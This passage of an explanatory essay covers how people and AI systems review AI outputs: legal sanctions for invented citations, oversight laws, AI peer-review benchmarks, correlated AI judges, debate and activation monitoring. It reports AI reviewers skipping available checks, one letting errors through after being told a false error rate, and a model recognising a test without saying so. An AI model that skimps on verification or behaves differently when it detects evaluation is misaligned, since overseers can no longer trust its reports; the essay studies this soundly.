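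Most faults that a reviewer stops never become public. A lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing, for example, has no reason to tell anyone. The successful reviews at Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues became public because they were part of experiments. Organisations sometimes publish their own failures, as Anthropic did with its models' unintended actions on real websites.

Charlotin's database has the same limitation. It covers decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI, so it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. It includes warnings as well as punishments. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction. Vaquill points out that the database gives no rate, because nobody knows how many unchallenged filings lawyers prepared with AI.

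Even the rise in cases is hard to interpret. Suppose lawyers draft 10,000 filings with invented citations in one year and 20,000 in the next, and the share they correct before filing rises from 90 to 95 per cent. They file 1,000 faulty documents each year. If judges and opponents notice a quarter of them in the first year and half in the second, the number of published cases doubles from 250 to 500, even though the lawyers have become better at checking.

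Published cases also favour faults that are easy to prove. Anyone can show that a book does not exist, but a misread judgment may pass for a weak argument. Harm to someone outside the organisation can be even harder to trace to an AI output. These collections therefore contain many incorrect outputs and few examples of a system doing the wrong task or causing harm outside the organisation, but this is not evidence that those two failures are rare.

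### What the law asks of a reviewer

The duty in *Lnu v. Blanche* is demanding but clear, because a lawyer can obtain and read a cited case. A recruiter who sees an AI system's score of 62 out of 100 for a candidate has nothing comparable to look up. Legislators have taken different approaches to such decisions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring. It requires that overseers be able to override or stop such a system and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

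The requirement for separate confirmation fits the evidence that double checks lose much of their value when the second person follows the first. Knowing about automation bias offers weaker protection. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false message knew that the message alone was not enough reason to do so.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has explained how to carry out the role or who should hold it, and that many companies simply give it to someone they already employ.

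Colorado presumes the opposite, that a person who has seen an AI system's answer was influenced by it. The state's attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 for a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions. If a system ranks, scores or recommends a job candidate and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision, the rules presume that the result materially influenced the decision.

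The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence about the review. The person who decided should have analysed substantial information other than the AI output, and should have had enough time, the relevant expertise and the authority to conduct their own review. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees the AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that work. A manager who hires the first person on the ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

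Decisions that went against the AI's output also count as evidence. But a lack of them, like a high approval rate, can mean either careless review or a sound system, and an employer who wants a good record could encourage staff to overrule the system occasionally for show. Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would be more informative.

Rebutting the presumption affects whether the law covers the tool, but does not settle whether the employer discriminated. Where the law applies, rejected candidates can ask for a person to review the decision, and the reviewer must not use AI. Staney adds that the rules are not yet final and a court order has paused enforcement.

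In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. The individual can then contest the decision and obtain human intervention, among other rights. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that involvement must be more than a token gesture. Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against all the available information, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. A decision is still automated if the reviewer routinely applies the recommendation.

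The UK and Colorado approaches both consider what the person did, not only whether a person was present. Unlike the UK, Colorado lists the evidence an employer must be able to produce.

### Does the blame fall on the right person?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. In a 2019 paper she called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person in this position takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

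One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish does not deny the mistakes, but argues that automation had left pilots with less practice at the skills they suddenly needed, much as Bainbridge had described.

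The lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* do not fit this description, because they chose how their firm worked and could have read the cases. A programmer who approves the fiftieth permission prompt of the afternoon fits it much better. The log will record the programmer's approval, even though the prompt shows a single command and may not reveal which files that command will destroy.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they ask people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its errors, which research suggests people cannot do reliably. The policies then do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system and blame the staff when it fails. Green would instead require the agency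 to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before using the system.

The experiments on catch rates give this argument considerable support, but "cannot" is too strong for some tasks. People can find out whether a court case exists, and the most experienced readers of brain scans ignored the AI's false findings. Green's objection is strongest where the reviewer has little information besides the output, and weakest where the law requires a specific check that a person can complete.

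Someone should still answer for the result. An AI system has no licence to lose and cannot pay a fine, so without a reviewer, either the organisation is responsible or nobody is. People who have lost a job or a benefit also need someone with the power to reconsider the decision. And a responsible person can change how the work is done. After the court's questions, the immigration firm hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief the graduates prepare.

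Penalties alone may be a poor incentive. Among the US cases involving lawyers in which the database records an amount, Vaquill found a median of $3,000, though some of these amounts are awards of legal fees. Suppose reading the authorities in a brief costs a firm $1,000 in staff time. If a $3,000 payment were the only thing at stake, the reading would save money only when the chance of having to pay exceeded one in three. Lawyers also risk suspension and embarrassment, which raise the stakes a good deal. The number of cases has still kept growing, though it might have grown faster without the penalties.

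The people who organise the work can also be held responsible. In April 2026 a federal judge fined a California lawyer primarily for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes the decision as rare. Colorado's rules similarly require the employer, not the recruiter, to prove that the review was real. This answers part of Elish's objection, because an employer who must prove this has a reason to give the recruiter enough time.

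The conditions that recur in these rules and proposals are time, competence, authority and independent information. An outsider can test each of them. Dividing working hours by the number of outputs gives the time available for each one, and checking whether reviewers catch planted errors gives some idea of their competence. Authority is harder to measure, but an outsider can ask what happened to the last person who rejected an output. To test for independent information, they can check whether the reviewer has access to anything the AI system did not write.

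It would be fair to hold the manager in the accounts example responsible for the deletions if the manager had spent an afternoon checking the order histories, called the accountant and had the power to cancel the job. But if a clerk had ten seconds to approve the message "remove 4,000 inactive accounts", whoever designed that approval step should answer for the deletions instead.

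## How well AI systems check the work of AI systems

A clerk with ten seconds to approve 4,000 deletions cannot read them all, but an AI system can. One proposal for handling high volume is to have AI reviewers read everything. People would see only what those reviewers flag, what they disagree about, and a random sample of what they pass. Parts of this already exist. Automated reviewers cover 84 per cent of pull requests at the company that doubled its output, and Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than its 1,053 testers refused.

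Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a version for scientific research. A fresh agent with no memory of the work reviews each result. Experts then check a random sample of the results the agents accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field would rely on agents for a given kind of result only while audits showed that the agents judged it no worse than people do. In this design, only the experts' check of the random sample can reveal faults that every AI reviewer misses.

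AI review could save people a lot of time. In the earlier worked example, people spent 500 hours reading 10,000 outputs and caught 88 of the 200 faults. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 71 per cent of the faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound outputs. People would then read the 632 flagged outputs and a sample of 300 others, which would take about 47 hours.

But someone still has to recognise each flagged fault as real. If people confirm only 44 per cent of the 142 real faults flagged, the company stops 62 faults, fewer than before. To stop as many as before, they must confirm 62 per cent. A flag that points to the faulty line should make real faults easier to recognise, though one that only reads "check this" may not.

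### Errors planted in research papers

The 71 per cent figure is the best result from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was too easy for current models, so Litvak began deleting text as well as altering it. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main outcome. An AI judge then matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors. The table shows seven of the eleven set-ups tested.

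| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial service | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | 30 | 125 |
| All eleven together | 93 | 3,641 |

Litvak did not measure false alarms. Most of the comments do not concern planted errors, and they may or may not describe real weaknesses in the original papers. Systems that commented more also tended to catch more planted errors, which may be partly because they were more willing to flag possible errors. A reader would have to go through 3,641 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, to find all 93 catches.

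All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak removed from one paper the information about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan before carrying it out) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

To notice that a sentence has been deleted, a reviewer has to know what should have been there. Litvak cites research in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had the original for comparison. The lawsuit missing from the supplier report and the export missing from the deletion plan are similar omissions. A list of what every paper must state would reveal some omissions, but only of items that somebody had thought to list.

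The best AI result compares well with that of the BMJ's reviewers, who found about a third of the errors planted in their papers, although the papers and errors were different. Litvak spot-checked the 100 planted errors rather than verifying each one by hand. Nobody knows whether real papers contain a similar mix of errors. The tests date from March and June 2026, and newer models may do better.

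### Which errors AI reviewers catch

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured AI reviewers' false flags as well as the errors they caught. They had AI models insert 357 errors into copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all too recent for the tested models to have seen in training. The table compares three of the twelve reviewers. GPT-5.5 read each paper with long instructions. Claude Code had similar instructions and could also run programs and download papers. Skepthical, which the researchers built, combines several models and must retrieve the cited papers.

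| Share of errors caught | Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics: Claude Code | Astrophysics: Skepthical | Machine learning: GPT-5.5 | Machine learning: Claude Code | Machine learning: Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citations | 18% | 27% | 47% | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 80% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 71% | 74% | 91% | 71% | 78% |
| General issues, such as contradictions | 73% | 56% | 82% | 84% | 76% | 84% |
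| All errors | 61% | 61% | 71% | 81% | 73% | 77% |

Citations in astrophysics were the hardest to check, because a reviewer often has to open the cited paper to see that its findings differ from what the citation claims. Claude Code could download cited papers but never did in the astrophysics runs. Skepthical had to download them, and it did better. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature.

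The instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers used a single sentence to ask Claude Code for a referee's report, it ran no programs and caught 29 per cent of the astrophysics errors. With the long instructions, it wrote 21 programs and caught 61 per cent. A company that buys a capable model and types "please review this" may get much less checking than the model can do.

On papers without inserted errors, judges found fewer than 10 per cent of flags clearly wrong for most systems. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, judges rejected 30 per cent of these flags in astrophysics papers and 67 per cent in machine learning papers.

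These percentages are shares of flags, so they do not show how many sound papers would be sent to a person. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the judges found only three of the flags clearly wrong. If any flag sent a paper to a person, the AI reviewer would probably save little reading, so it would have to sort serious flags from trivial ones.

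The judges were mostly AI models, and a person checked how they matched flags to errors on only one paper. The benchmark also does not cover missing controls or inadequate experiments, so its higher scores are not evidence that AI reviewers have become better at noticing omissions.

### How hard an AI reviewer looks

Claude Code was able to open the cited papers but didn't make the effort to open any. Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* studied this kind of failure directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that another model had drafted from companies' quarterly filings. Each brief contained nine figures, and some briefs had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period.

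The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it missed as 10 hours (600 minutes). A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were faulty (27/600).

When Lijo stated the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At 2 per cent, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5 per cent, it checked every line in 54 per cent of reviews, and at 10 per cent or more it did so in all of them. It rarely checked just a few lines, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

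This kind of reviewer depends on being given the right error rate. When Lijo told it the rate was 3 per cent but the true rate was 30, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, so wrong figures reached 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs. Using the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief but let through errors that wasted 135 minutes per brief.

Warning the reviewer did not help. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer noted that the 3 per cent figure was unverified but checked nothing.

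The reviewer corrected the error all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed it. By contrast, some of the programmers who supervised a coding agent ran a test that exposed a problem but misread the result. Requiring an AI reviewer like this one to make every lookup, or withholding the drafter's reputation from it, would probably work better than asking it to take more care. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading descriptions restored the catch rate.

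The experiment used one model on an easy task. The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, and pairing it with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone. Review added nothing there, but Lijo could know that only because somebody had checked the briefs against the filings.

### Nine judges and about two votes

An obvious remedy for a reviewer's misses is to add more reviewers, but the gain depends on how far their errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

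k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five such judges would be worth about 2.0 votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would together have been right about 94 per cent of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a team can identify the best model only if it has trustworthy answers to test the models against.

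Using models from different companies made their errors only slightly less alike, with a correlation of 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within them. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike. On the same questions, people's errors overlapped less, and by a rough estimate ten people would have been worth about six independent votes.

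Agreement between AI reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. All nine reviewers gave the same answer to 319 questions and were wrong on 9 per cent of those, where independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Disagreement was a more useful signal, because the other 681 questions contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. People who read only those disputed questions would see nine tenths of the errors, but would still have to read two thirds of the questions. They would miss the remaining 29 errors unless they also checked a random sample that happened to include them.

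These were classification questions, many of which people also disagree about, and several of the models are old. The overlap may be larger or smaller for errors in reviewing code or long reports.

Pooling looks better in Litvak's test, where it raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. Litvak counted an error as caught if any one system mentioned it, while Kohli's judges decided by vote. Litvak's rule catches more errors but also includes every system's false alarms.

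Even in Litvak's test, all eleven systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing even one error would have been below 2 per cent. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. A second, different reviewer is often worth adding, but a tenth will probably miss the errors that the first nine missed.

### People who judge with AI help

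AI systems can also help a person judge. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides, so each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Non-experts answered questions on unfamiliar topics in technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read the arguments and chose again.

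| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AI systems | 41% | 58% |
| One AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The improvement after a debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but 58 per cent is still poor when guessing would score 50. The comparison with the adviser is weaker because the final gap of nine points is only about 1.2 times its standard error, based on the groups of 92 and 80 people that the percentages imply. Combining independent votes helped, but letting people discuss the debate with each other before answering again added nothing.

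An adviser that argues for an assigned answer will help some people and mislead others. Carro and colleagues found both effects when an AI model was the judge. The adviser lowered accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent among judges the researchers had told to hold a correct belief, and raised it from 11 to 21 per cent among those told to hold a false one. A single AI verdict attached to a document resembles this adviser more than a debate, and gives the reviewer no opposing case to compare it with.

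Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. Among judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48. After debate, stronger AI judges were much more accurate than the human participants, mainly because they knew more at the start. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found that AI judges were more accurate than people after a debate, at 78.5 per cent compared with 70.1.

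A debater might also win without the better evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) names four weaknesses in judges that a debater could exploit: anchoring on an early claim, respecting jargon, overlooking fallacies and preferring longer arguments.

### Monitoring what a model does not write down

These reviewers can judge only what a system writes or does. Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic research team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this evidence may reveal less as models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

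Another approach is to examine activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry much of the activation's information. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent but false description could still mislead a reviewer.

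In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that because written reasoning reveals less than it used to, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. This suggests the team does not consider such monitoring finished.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues detected signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. If an AI reviewer checks more carefully when it recognises a test, its catch rate on planted errors will overstate its catch rate in ordinary work. Testers should therefore mix outputs containing planted errors with real outputs, with nothing to distinguish them.

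### What is left for people

An AI reviewer given the request "remove inactive accounts" and a list of accounts with no recent login may well interpret "inactive" as the agent did, and ten more such reviewers may agree. Somebody has to tell them that the company wants to remove people who have stopped buying, and that customers also order by telephone.

The reviewer also needs the telephone orders themselves and the rule about tax records. Skepthical's results on astrophysics citations suggest that giving a reviewer a missing document can help a lot, while Kohli's formula implies that going from five judges to nine adds only about a fifth of a vote. A manager with a limited budget should probably ask the accountant what the reviewer ought to know before paying for another model.

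People also have to decide which mistakes matter. Lijo's reviewer weighed the time spent checking against the time lost to an error, but Lijo had chosen both figures. If each missed error had meant one lost hour instead of ten, a full check would have been worthwhile only when more than 45 per cent of drafts were faulty. Being good at reading filings doesn't enable a reviewer to judge how much a wrong figure would cost a particular client.

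Finally, someone has to test the AI reviewer. A useful test includes both deletions and false statements, since a reviewer can do well on one and badly on the other. It also includes a slow check of a random sample of the outputs the reviewer passed. The testers need to keep practising the task themselves, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and have enough time to look for what is missing.
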